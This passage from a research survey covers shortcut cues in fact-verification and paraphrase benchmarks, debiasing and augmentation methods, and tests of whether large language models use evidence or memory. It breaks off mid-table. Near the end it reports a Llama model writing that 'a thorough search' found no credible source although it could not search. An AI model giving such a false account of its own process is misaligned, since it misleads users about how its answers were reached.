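Every method improves on ordinary BERT, by 2.6 to 6.7 points on version 1 and 0.9 to 4.6 on version 2. Only product of experts consistently loses much on FEVER itself. It lost more in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their bias-only model was a TinyBERT that saw both the claim and the evidence, rather than a claim-only classifier. Such a model will solve some examples properly, and product of experts then discounts those too.

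Version 2 is the better test of these methods because its groups of four appear to be complete, in which case every claim-only rule scores 50%. On version 1, a claim-only rule that contradicts FEVER's cues does better than one that follows them. If a model overcorrected so far that it got only 20% of the originals right from the claim alone, it would score 60% on version 1 without reading any evidence. The high scores on FEVER rule out a complete reversal of the cues, but a partial reversal could have contributed to the gains on version 1.

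Other studies have not reproduced the largest published gain for product of experts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported a rise from 56.5% to 66.3% on FEVER Symmetric. Utama and colleagues got 61.7% on version 1 in *Mind the Trade-off* (see the table). Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) reimplemented several methods in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, and their product of experts model scored 61.9%, up from a baseline of 56.0%. Korakakis and colleagues also got 61.9%. The true gain is therefore probably four to six points. Mendelson and Belinkov also tested confidence regularisation with a bias model trained on a small sample, but it scored 56.2%, no real improvement.

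Results for the debiased models other than confidence regularisation also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 3.9 points over five runs. A single run could easily make one method look better than another.

The self-debiasing paper also seems to mix two versions of FEVER Symmetric. It takes a score of 66.2% for product of experts with a known bias from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues and lists it next to 63.1% for ordinary BERT. The 63.1% baseline looks like version 2, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' own baseline of 56.5% looks like version 1, so the 3.1-point gain in the table is probably a difference between scores on two different tests.

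Some methods also depend on settings that researchers may have chosen by looking at a challenge set. Lyu and colleagues compared settings for DCT, and the three values they adopted were the ones that scored best on HANS. DCT scored 68.3% on HANS with a confidence threshold of 0.6 and 64.9% with a threshold of 0.8, while product of experts scored 67.3%, so the choice of threshold determined which method ranked higher. Researchers with a new dataset and no challenge set could not choose the threshold this way. Utama and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their self-debiasing settings from the training data alone, and their results on FEVER Symmetric were almost as good as with a known bias: 65.3% to 66.1%, from a baseline of 63.1%.

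A better pretrained model can help more than any of these methods. In Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' experiments, XLNet-large, which is larger than the BERT in the table, scored 68.8% on version 1 with ordinary training. Adding the second training phase on forgettable examples raised this to 75.3%, still below the 94% of checked labels that annotators had agreed with.

### Better judgement on PAWS, or more "no" answers?

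A model trained on QQP labels nearly every PAWS pair a paraphrase, although about 70% of the pairs are not. Anything that makes the model answer "no" more often will therefore raise its accuracy. Utama and colleagues report accuracy separately for duplicates and non-duplicates, so readers can check for this. If a program ignores the questions and answers "yes" at random, its two accuracies add up to 100% no matter how often it answers "yes", so only a sum above 100% is evidence that a model can tell the pairs apart.

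| Model | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates | Sum for PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Always "no" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Ordinary BERT | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% | 106.7 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 51.7% | 121.4 |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% | 120.9 |
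| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% | 110.8 |

Product of experts improves accuracy on non-duplicates by 40 points, but more than half of this gain could come from answering "no" more often. Changing a random 27% of BERT's "yes" answers to "no" would lower accuracy on duplicates to 71.0%, the same as with product of experts, and raise accuracy on non-duplicates to 33.9%. The remaining 16 points require some ability to tell which pairs are paraphrases.

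Even that ability may not be new. On HANS, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT could separate the two labels fairly well if they accepted "entailment" only at a very high probability. Fine-tuning on forgettable examples moved the best threshold to 0.5. Part of the improvement came from this shift, and the same may be true for PAWS.

Utama and colleagues report F1 scores instead of accuracies in the self-debiasing paper, which makes one comparison misleading. With the "reweighting" loss, self-debiasing raised F1 for PAWS non-duplicates by 52.3 points, while using a bias-only model built around overlap raised it by 33.6. They present this as a case where self-debiasing is more effective.

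The F1 scores for both labels can be turned back into accuracies. If C is the share of pairs that the model correctly gives a label and E is the share of all its errors, F1 for that label is 2C/(2C + E), and the two C values and E add up to 1. Taking 31.3% of the pairs as paraphrases, as in the whole of PAWS-QQP, gives these approximate results:

| Bias-only model | F1, duplicates | F1, non-duplicates | Accuracy, duplicates | Accuracy, non-duplicates | Sum |
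|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built around overlap | 49.7 | 51.2 | 78% | 38% | 116 |
| Found by self-debiasing | 43.7 | 69.9 | 49% | 66% | 115 |

The two models distinguish the pairs about equally well, but the self-debiased one just answers "no" more often. Self-debiasing with product of experts also reduced F1 for duplicates on QQP from 87.9 to 77.4.

The newest method in this group does better, though the same doubt applies. Korakakis and colleagues compared ten debiasing methods with ordinary training, using BERT and five runs each. Three of the ten appear below. The researchers don't say which version of FEVER Symmetric they used, but ordinary BERT's score suggests version 1.

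| Method | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant answer | at most about 50% | 52.9% | 50% or 63%, depending on the split | about 72% |
| Ordinary BERT | 88.4% | 55.9% | 90.2% | 33.8% |
| Product of experts | 86.5% | 61.9% | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Confidence regularisation | 87.1% | 62.4% | 89.8% | 52.7% |
| Interpolated Learning | 87.8% | 68.7% | 89.8% | 56.9% |

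Interpolated Learning gained 12.8 points on FEVER Symmetric and 23.1 on PAWS, and lost less than a point on each original test. The best scores among the other nine debiasing methods were 64.1% on FEVER Symmetric and 53.8% on PAWS. The standard deviations for Interpolated Learning were about one point, so random variation in training does not explain its lead. But confidence regularisation scored 52.7% on PAWS in these experiments, compared with 39.8% in Utama and colleagues' experiments. The set-up can evidently matter as much as the method, and nobody has yet repeated the Interpolated Learning result in a different set-up.

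Larger models also improve. T5-3B, which has about three billion parameters, went from 72.4% to 79.7% on FEVER Symmetric and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS. XLNet-large reached 65.2% on PAWS with forgettable examples. These are the highest PAWS scores among the experiments here that didn't train on PAWS pairs, but always answering "not a paraphrase" would score higher.

Confidence regularisation did beat that baseline after Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data. It scored 77.1% on the other 10,000 PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for ordinary BERT and about 69% for always answering "no". QQP alone has very few pairs whose sentences share the same words but differ in meaning, so a training method has few such examples to give more weight to.

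### The cue remains in the representations

A debiased model could improve because it no longer encodes the cue, or because it still encodes the cue but responds to it differently. Mendelson and Belinkov used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal representation of an example as input, to distinguish these possibilities. For FEVER, the probe predicted whether the claim contained one of 27 negative words. Half of the probe's examples did, so always giving the same answer would score 50%.

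They also measured how easily the probe learned. Their compression score is the number of bits needed to transmit the answers when each is treated as equally likely, divided by the number needed with the probe's help. The second number includes the bits needed to train the probe. A score of 1 means the probe is useless, and higher scores mean the information is easier to extract.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | FEVER Symmetric |
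|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.37 | 56.9% | – |
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.64 | 71.0% | – |
| Ordinary BERT, fine-tuned on FEVER | 2.97 | 85.0% | 56.0% |
| Seven debiased models | 3.00 to 3.31 | 86.4% to 87.9% | 56.2% to 62.2% |

Negative words were slightly easier to detect in every debiased model than in the ordinary one. But ordinary fine-tuning caused most of the increase, and several of the differences between debiased and ordinary models were no larger than the variation between runs. The effect was larger for word overlap in MNLI, where compression rose from 3.2 to as much as 4.9. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test QQP.

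Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that the more successful a method is at debiasing predictions, the easier the bias is to extract. The evidence for this is mixed. They correlated robustness with compression, which measures how easily the bias can be extracted, across seven combinations of dataset and cue. The correlation was positive in six, but it was only 0.29 for FEVER and was −0.26 for negative words in MNLI. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, so it would have to be roughly 0.7 to 0.8 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and none of the seven does. Debiased focal loss on MNLI provides better evidence. When they raised γ from 1 to 4, which discounts biased examples more strongly, overlap became steadily easier to extract.

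Lyu and colleagues repeated the probing on FEVER, with similar results for the older methods. The probe was right 81.8% of the time for ordinary BERT, 84.6% for product of experts, 82.5% for confidence regularisation and 78.3% for DCT, which had the best scores on FEVER Symmetric. A method can therefore improve performance on a challenge set without making the cue easier to detect, but even DCT left most of the information in place.

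These results don't mean that debiased models rely on the cue more, because a probe only measures what information a representation contains, and the model's own classifier may use that information differently or not at all. A model also needs to detect negation and overlap to do these tasks properly, as Joshi and colleagues' erasure experiment suggested for overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov likewise say that a more extractable bias isn't necessarily bad, since their probe detects only whether a negative word is present, not how the model uses it.

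These methods weaken the link between "did not" and REFUTES in the model's answers, but the phrase is still easy to detect in the model's representations, so removal of the cue can't explain the higher scores. Anyone who reuses the representations and trains a new classifier on ordinary FEVER data could bring the shortcut back.

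## Can different training data stop a model from using the cue?

Methods that reweight training examples need examples that contradict the cue. QQP has very few, so researchers have tried adding some. If the training data has enough supported claims with "did not", or enough question pairs with the same words and different meanings, a model that relies on the cue makes errors that substantially raise its loss during ordinary training.

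### What a few hundred exceptions can do

Pretrained models often do better on challenge sets than models trained from scratch. Tu and colleagues found that this is because pretrained models learn more from the few training examples that contradict the correlation, called minority examples, rather than because pretraining prepares them for patterns that the task's data lacks. In MNLI, Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. McCoy and colleagues, who counted differently, had found 261. In QQP, the minority examples are the 247 non-duplicate pairs with identical bags of words.

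To test their explanation, Tu and colleagues ranked MNLI's non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, the same as a constant answer. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause this drop. The scores for each part of HANS fit this result. About 85% of the 727 pairs contradict the general overlap rule, and BERT scored 75.8% on the part of HANS that tests this rule, compared with 59.1% and 52.7% on the parts that test the two narrower rules, where a constant answer also scores 50%.

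Models also learn the exceptions late. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. Stopping training when in-distribution accuracy levels off is therefore too early.

The same models improved much less on PAWS-QQP.

| Model | HANS, trained on MNLI | PAWS-QQP, trained on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant answer | 50% | about 72% |
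| Overlap rule applied to every pair | 50% | about 28% |
| BERT without pretraining | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT, large version | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, large version | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Part of the gap between 77.1% on HANS and 39.5% on PAWS-QQP comes from the mix of labels, because the overlap rule scores 22 points lower on PAWS-QQP. A fairer comparison measures the model's error rate against the rule's. The large RoBERTa model's error rate was about 54% lower than the rule's on HANS (27.1 of 50 points) and about 16% lower on PAWS-QQP (11.5 of 72).

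Tu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the difficulty of the pattern. QQP has a third as many minority examples as MNLI, and PAWS pairs are harder to learn from. Their sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar. A typical PAWS question is "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?", paired with a version that swaps "poor" and "rich".

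Tu and colleagues then trained BERT on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS, which raised its PAWS-QQP score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 minority examples from QQP lowered the score to 38.2%. Removing 228 random QQP pairs lowered it only to 44.3%, as did removing the 727 minority examples from MNLI. Most of the gain therefore depended on 228 of about 364,000 QQP pairs.

However, all 228 pairs are labeled "not duplicate", and every one of these scores is below the 72% for always answering "no". BERT may therefore have learned little more than to answer "no" more often. The HANS results are better evidence of learning because HANS has equal numbers of both labels.

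### Contrasting evidence from Wikipedia's edits

If a few hundred exceptions help, many thousands should help more. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay obtained them from Wikipedia's edit history. When an edit changes a fact, the old and new sentences are nearly identical, but a claim about that fact can be true according to one and false according to the other. One edit raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence refutes the claim that Prius sales exceeded 5 million, and the new one supports it.

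The researchers collected about 200 million revisions and used a BERT classifier to pick 304,671 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact. Annotators confirmed 107,056 of them. For each edit, the annotators wrote two claims where possible, one supported by the old sentence and refuted by the new, and one the other way round. They used the label NEI when the sentences did not contradict each other outright. This produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. The researchers added 163,180 synthetic pairs by rewriting FEVER examples in the same way as for FEVER Symmetric, which brought the full dataset, VitaminC, to nearly 489,000 pairs.

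The design removes the cue in the claim. A claim-only classifier trained on the pairs from real edits scored 50%, the same as always answering SUPPORTS. The synthetic part uses the same design as FEVER Symmetric, so no claim-only rule can beat a constant answer there.

The next table gives results for ALBERT-base. The last column is the percentage of FEVER claims for which the model changed its verdict when given contrasting evidence.

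| Training data | FEVER, three labels | FEVER Symmetric, two labels | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, constant answer | 33.3% | 50% | 0% |
| FEVER | 95.1% | 81.2% | 55.5% |
| FEVER and MNLI | 95.6% | 85.7% | 61.9% |
| VitaminC | 74.6% | 90.2% | 84.1% |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.9% |

The Symmetric scores are all multiples of 1/712, so the researchers evidently used the version 0.2 test set. The accuracy of a larger ALBERT model on this set rose from 87.1% to 94.8%, which leaves only 37 errors. Wrong labels could account for many of those errors, since annotators disagreed with about 6% of the labels they checked in the first version.

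Adding MNLI, which was not built to contrast evidence, produced 4.5 points of the base model's 10.4-point gain, so part of the benefit may come from more varied data. The synthetic third of VitaminC was also built the same way as the test. But the models also improved on the supported and refuted claims from FEVER 2.0, which the breakers had written for quite different attacks. The base model rose from 62.0% to 68.8% and the larger one from 72.6% to 80.9%. The researchers do not report the mix of labels in that set, so it is unknown what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

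### Generating the contrasting pairs

Annotators wrote VitaminC's claims by hand. *CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021) automates this work. It starts from a supported FEVER claim, such as one saying that the filming of *Little Miss Sunshine* took over 30 days. A language model trained on pairs of true and false claims changes "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days". A program then finds the replaced words in the evidence and makes the same substitution there. Pairing each claim with each version of the evidence gives a group of four pairs, as in FEVER Symmetric. The program leaves the evidence unchanged if more than three words have changed in the claim, because longer substitutions often produce nonsense.

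The generated pairs increase the training data by 58%. The table shows BERT's average accuracy over five runs, including on Fool Me Twice, a set of claims people wrote for a game. Lee and colleagues do not give constant-answer scores for the last two columns.

| Training | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER 2.0 claims | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | at most about 50% | 52.9% | – | – |
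| Ordinary | 86.2% | 58.8% | 49.7% | 40.8% |
| With paraphrased claims added | 84.3% | 59.0% | 52.5% | 40.6% |
| Product of experts | 86.5% | 65.3% | 51.1% | 46.7% |
| CrossAug | 85.3% | 68.9% | 51.8% | 44.2% |

*IBADR* (2023), which describes another way of refining training data, lists CrossAug's 68.9% under version 1 of the test. CrossAug gained 10.1 points there, but only 2.1 and 3.4 on the other two challenge sets. Simple paraphrasing did slightly better on the FEVER 2.0 claims, and product of experts did better on Fool Me Twice. CrossAug's clear advantage is on the test that shares its group-of-four design.

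The altered evidence helps more than the altered claims. BERT scored 61.0% on FEVER Symmetric with only the altered claims added to its training data, and 67.1% with only the altered evidence added. An altered claim paired with the original evidence always has the label REFUTES, and the language model often creates it by inserting a negation, so these pairs may even strengthen the link between "did not" and REFUTES. Altered evidence gives an original claim a second label, so a model must use the evidence to get both pairs right.

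CrossAug also helps when data is scarce. BERT trained on 1% of FEVER's training examples (2,427) plus the pairs generated from them did better on FEVER Symmetric than BERT trained on all of FEVER without generated pairs. Product of experts helped little at that size. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that, with full-size data, CLEVER beat CrossAug by at least 5.85 points on unbiased claims. CLEVER subtracts the output of a claim-only model from that of a model that uses both the claim and the evidence.

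### Fine-tuning on a few pairs without forgetting the rest

An option that takes much less work is to train a model on FEVER and then fine-tune it on a few hundred balanced pairs. Thorne and Vlachos did this with the 708 development pairs of FEVER Symmetric 0.2 and tested on the other 712. The fine-tuned models became much better at the symmetric test but worse at FEVER itself, a loss of earlier learning called catastrophic forgetting.

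To limit it, they used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes it costly to change the weights that matter most for FEVER. The loss during fine-tuning is

L(θ) = L_FT(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_FT is the ordinary loss on the 708 pairs, θᵢ is a weight of the network, and θᵢ* is its value after training on FEVER. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on FEVER are to that weight. Thorne and Vlachos approximated it by averaging squared gradients over a sample of FEVER examples. The constant λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

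They used λ = 10⁷. Suppose two weights both move by 0.001, and F is 0.2 for one and 0.0002 for the other (invented values). The penalty is 5,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.000001 = 1.0 for the important weight and 0.001 for the unimportant one. Fine-tuning will therefore mostly change weights that FEVER does not depend on. If every Fᵢ is 1, the formula becomes L2 regularisation, which treats all weights alike.

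| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, Symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 33.3% | 50% | 33.3% | 50% |
| FEVER only | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| FEVER mixed with the 708 pairs | 86.9% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| FEVER, then the 708 pairs | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| The same with L2 | 79.9% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 91.0% |
| The same with EWC | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |

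For BERT, EWC reduced the drop on FEVER from 8.1 points to 4.7, but it also lowered the score on the symmetric test by 2.0 points. Some of the forgetting occurred because the 708 pairs include no NEI examples, so fine-tuning discourages an answer that is correct for a third of FEVER's claims. Adding NEI examples might have prevented part of the drop without any penalty.

Mixing the pairs into FEVER from the start caused no forgetting. BERT gained only 4.5 points, which Thorne and Vlachos attribute to the pairs making up less than 1% of the data. Mixing looks like the better choice for RoBERTa, which gained 8.7 points and finished only 2.6 points below its EWC score, with nothing lost on FEVER.

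### Evidence with a necessary part missing

FEVER Symmetric has no NEI pairs, so none of these results show whether a model notices that its evidence is inadequate. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested this in fact verification in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*. They took examples that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had all labelled correctly, deleted sentences, dates, adjectives or other parts of the evidence, and asked annotators whether the remaining text was still sufficient. Their test set, SufficientFacts, has 3,000 examples from FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer, a dataset whose claims require several pieces of evidence.

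In 1,000 examples, all three models kept their verdict after the deletion, but annotators judged the remaining evidence insufficient in 430 of them. When all three models changed their verdict to "not enough information" (NEI), they were right in 972 of 1,000 cases. The models detected missing dates most often (63% of cases) and missing adverbs least often (21%).

Atanasova and colleagues used this asymmetry to create training data without annotators. If two models answered NEI after a deletion, the shortened evidence became an NEI example for training the third model. They also added an irrelevant but similar sentence to evidence that was already complete and kept the label, and they used that sentence alone as another NEI example.

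With this extra data, BERT's macro F1 on the FEVER part of SufficientFacts rose from 59.5 to 67.2. Always answering NEI would score about 27. BERT's score on FEVER's ordinary test also rose slightly, from 87.2 to 87.9, so the gain did not come from answering NEI indiscriminately. On the VitaminC part, BERT's score rose from 58.5 to 72.9. The low starting score suggests that training on contrasting evidence had not taught it to recognise incomplete evidence reliably.

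These experiments did not include FEVER Symmetric, so they show only indirectly whether the extra data weakens claim-only bias. In one check, Atanasova and colleagues gave the models claims without evidence. Models trained on FEVER failed to answer NEI in less than 4% of cases before the extra training and less than 1% after it. But an empty evidence field is easy to recognise, and a model that recognises it may still rely on "did not" even when it is given evidence. Stored knowledge also remained a problem, since RoBERTa still refuted the claim "The Times is a website" without any evidence.

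### Counterfactuals written by language models

Newer language models can write contrasting examples more freely than CrossAug, which substitutes words. The main result so far is on NLI and has not been tested on FEVER or QQP. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first searched SNLI for phrases that give away the label, using a modified LMI based on the logarithm of a phrase's frequency. For contradiction, ordinary LMI ranked "in the" first, although only 42% of its occurrences have that label. The modified score ranked "nobody is" first, and all of its occurrences are labeled contradiction.

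GPT-5 mini then rewrote the premises of examples containing these phrases so that a different label became correct, without changing the hypotheses. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it changed the premise to put two boys on a trampoline indoors. Two language models had to approve each example, but one was GPT-5 mini, so its errors could have passed the check.

ELECTRA-Small, a small model already trained on SNLI, was trained further on 14,631 of these rewritten examples and their originals. The contrast test has 468 originals and their rewritten versions, and consistency again requires the model to get both versions right.

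| Further training | SNLI accuracy | Contrast accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 33.3% | 41.7% | 0% |
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Contrasting examples only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| The same, mixed with ordinary SNLI examples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

In the mixed version, half of the training data was ordinary examples, randomly resampled for each pass. This avoided most of the forgetting without a penalty like EWC's or the dilution that had limited BERT's gain when Thorne and Vlachos mixed their data. However, the same procedure produced the other training examples and the contrast test. Román Jaimes did not test the model on HANS or on contrast sets written by people, so the gain may partly come from training on GPT-5 mini's style of edits.

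### Can anyone balance a dataset completely?

Most of these projects try to balance the data so that a cue no longer predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this can never remove every spurious correlation. Gardner and colleagues had called for balancing each individual word across labels, but word combinations can be misleading too. In a toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise the two-word phrases. It may then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

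Balancing combinations of features across the labels as well eventually leaves the model nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Input | Correct output | Output of the example added to balance the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Some functions have two inputs that together determine the output, though neither predicts it alone. If the added examples balance the pairs too, each pair appears equally often with each output, and no model can learn the function. Likewise, balancing the labels for every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, would remove all information about them.

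A group of four in FEVER Symmetric has the same structure as XOR, with the claim and the evidence as the two inputs. This suggests that fact verification data should be balanced for the claims and the evidence separately, but not for their combination, because the correct label depends on it. But the combination can also contain cues. Atanasova and colleagues report that FEVER's evidence contains on average 69% of the words in supported claims, 59% in refuted claims and 54% in NEI claims. VitaminC's annotators avoided copying phrases where they could, yet supporting evidence still overlaps slightly more with the claim than refuting evidence does.

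Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balance is undesirable, because people rely on default assumptions when context is incomplete. For example, someone asked who the president of the United States is will assume the question is about the present. A model trained on fully balanced data would lack these defaults. This objection is weaker for FEVER, whose labels should depend only on the supplied text, than for paraphrase identification, where shared words are real evidence of shared meaning. Training on PAWS pairs alone would teach a model to discount that evidence, which is a reason to mix them with QQP. Zhang and colleagues did this and raised BERT's PAWS-QQP score without lowering its QQP score.

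Schwartz and Stanovsky still accept that partial balancing can improve generalisation. They recommend including more contexts such as negation and sarcasm, letting models abstain, and replacing large-scale fine-tuning with learning from a few examples or none. To show why models should be able to abstain, they gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews a sentence whose writer was very surprised that a film was not what they had expected. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence does not reveal whether the surprise was pleasant.

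### Learning the task or the format of the test

A model that improves after training on challenge examples may have learned the missing skill, or only how the challenge set's makers construct their examples. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes a way to interpret the results of such training. If a small number of challenge examples closes the gap between scores on the original and challenge tests, the original data probably lacked variety. If the gap remains, the model is probably too weak. If accuracy on the original test falls, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because they have different label proportions or artefacts.

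Better accuracy on a challenge test after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model understands the task. Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned an ESIM model on an NLI test about antonyms in which every correct answer is "contradiction". The model became nearly perfect on that test, but its accuracy on MNLI fell to just above chance because it had learned to answer "contradiction" to everything.

A better check uses a second challenge set that tests the same skill with different examples. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, point out that a model can learn one challenge set and still fail another about the same phenomenon, for instance because the second has more complex grammar. Two NLI studies of counterfactual examples written by people support this caution. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*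 (2020) found that adding such examples had no advantage over adding a similar amount of ordinary data, and sometimes gave worse results on challenge examples. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) found that models trained on one kind of edit did poorly on other kinds. Covering more kinds of edits with the same amount of data improved results on MNLI.

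Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay made a comparable check by training ALBERT on PAWS and then using it to decide which Wikipedia revisions changed a fact. The model reached an F1 score of 93.4 on PAWS, but its AUC on the revisions was 72.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Measuring how much of the sentence had changed gave 71.3%, and an ALBERT trained on VitaminC's revisions reached 92.0%. The researchers suspect that PAWS's swapped names and words differ too much from the edits people make. Many of those edits change a number or add a detail, so the PAWS model may still have learned to use word order, but it had not learned to tell in general whether two similar sentences state the same facts.

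## Do large language models judge claims from the evidence or from memory?

A model fine-tuned on FEVER can learn that "did not" predicts REFUTES. A large language model can instead do the task from a prompt, a written instruction that sometimes includes a few worked examples. Without fine-tuning on FEVER's labels, it is less likely to rely on such phrases. But its training text probably included Wikipedia, and perhaps FEVER itself, so it may already have stored the fact that Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. It can then use that fact to label the claim correctly without using the evidence, whereas a claim-only classifier relies on the claim's wording.

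### What models get right without evidence

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, asked five open models to label claims as supported or refuted, first from the claim alone and then with the annotators' evidence. The table gives their two-label results for 4,000 FEVEROUS claims, sampled to balance the labels.

| Model | Claim only | Claim and evidence |
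|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | about 50% | about 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62% | 82% |

With only the claim, the models scored 11 to 14 points above a constant answer, and with evidence they scored 26 to 32 points above it. Claim-only BERT had found few usable cues in FEVEROUS, so stored facts probably account for most of the models' gain without evidence. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better from memory than the 8-billion one, though it made different mistakes. The larger model recognised 91% of the refuted claims but only 34% of the supported ones, so it seems to have answered "refuted" whenever it could not confirm a claim.

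Results on the other two datasets are less impressive when compared with giving every claim the same answer. On Climate-FEVER, a set of 907 claims about the climate, the models scored 72% to 83% without evidence, but the published figures imply that a constant answer would score about 72%. On HoVer they scored 53% to 64%, and a constant answer would score between 50% and 60%, depending on which model's figures are used for the estimate.

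Bernardelle and colleagues also placed the evidence inside irrelevant text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. With the evidence in the middle of a 16,384-token prompt (a token is a word or part of one), Qwen2.5-7B scored 52% on FEVEROUS, ten points below its score with no evidence. A model that fails to use the evidence therefore does not necessarily answer from memory instead. Qwen3-32B still scored 83% with the evidence in the same position.

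Larger models can do more from memory. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nine datasets, including X-FACT but not FEVER. It used AUC, which is 50% for guessing, to measure how well a model separates false claims from true ones. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0% without evidence. Three small models averaged 72.0% without evidence and 77.5% with the top five web search results. The study did not test GPT-4.1 with search results, so the 84.0% does not show that search is unnecessary.

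Whether a model answers from memory also depends on which labels it can choose. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied Llama-3.1-8B in a version of HerO, the baseline system for that year's FEVER competition. The competition used AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with four labels, one of which is "not enough evidence". Without evidence, the model chose that label for 47% of 500 claims. The full system, which searches for evidence, chose it for 2.4%.

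The two versions gave the same label for only 31.2% of the claims. Bakke and Heggelund do not report how often the answers from memory were correct. The model's explanations do not show where its answers came from. For a claim that Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial, it wrote that "a thorough search" had found no credible source, although it could not search.

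Memory can also affect which evidence a system finds. HerO first has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article, then searches for real text that resembles it. Bakke and Heggelund asked for articles that supported each claim and, separately, for articles that refuted it. The two sets of documents retrieved overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.42. The model refused at least once to write a supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, and a refuting one for only 2. Even so, each verdict's share of the final results differed from the baseline system's by at most four percentage points.

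### Taking away the cited evidence

A model that scores well with evidence may still have answered from memory. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test for this by removing the evidence in stages, a procedure they call Fact-Ablated Evaluation:

1. The model receives a claim and a set of numbered sentences. It gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it.
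2. A program deletes the cited sentences and asks the model about the same claim again.
3. The program repeats this until it has made four rounds of deletions.

All the claims are labeled SUPPORTS or REFUTES, but the model may also answer NEI (not enough information). NEI is the right answer once the relevant sentences have been removed.

Let aᵣ be the share of claims that receive their original FEVER label after r rounds of deletions, and let gᵣ = aᵣ/a₀. A model that depends on the evidence should have a high a₀ and a very low a₁. The three metrics are

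Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − g₁

End-State Retention = 1 − g₄

Ideal Offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4

Higher is better for all three. The name "End-State Retention" is confusing, because a high value means the model retained few of its verdicts.

Llama-3.1-8B's initial accuracy on FEVER was 83.08%, and its Immediate Sensitivity was 43.79%. Its g₁ is therefore 0.562, and its a₁ is 0.562 × 83.08%, or about 47%. After the program deleted the sentences the model cited, the model still gave the original label for nearly half of all claims. The last two columns of the table come from the same calculation.

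| Model | Accuracy at the start | Immediate Sensitivity | End-State Retention | Original label after one round | Original label after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
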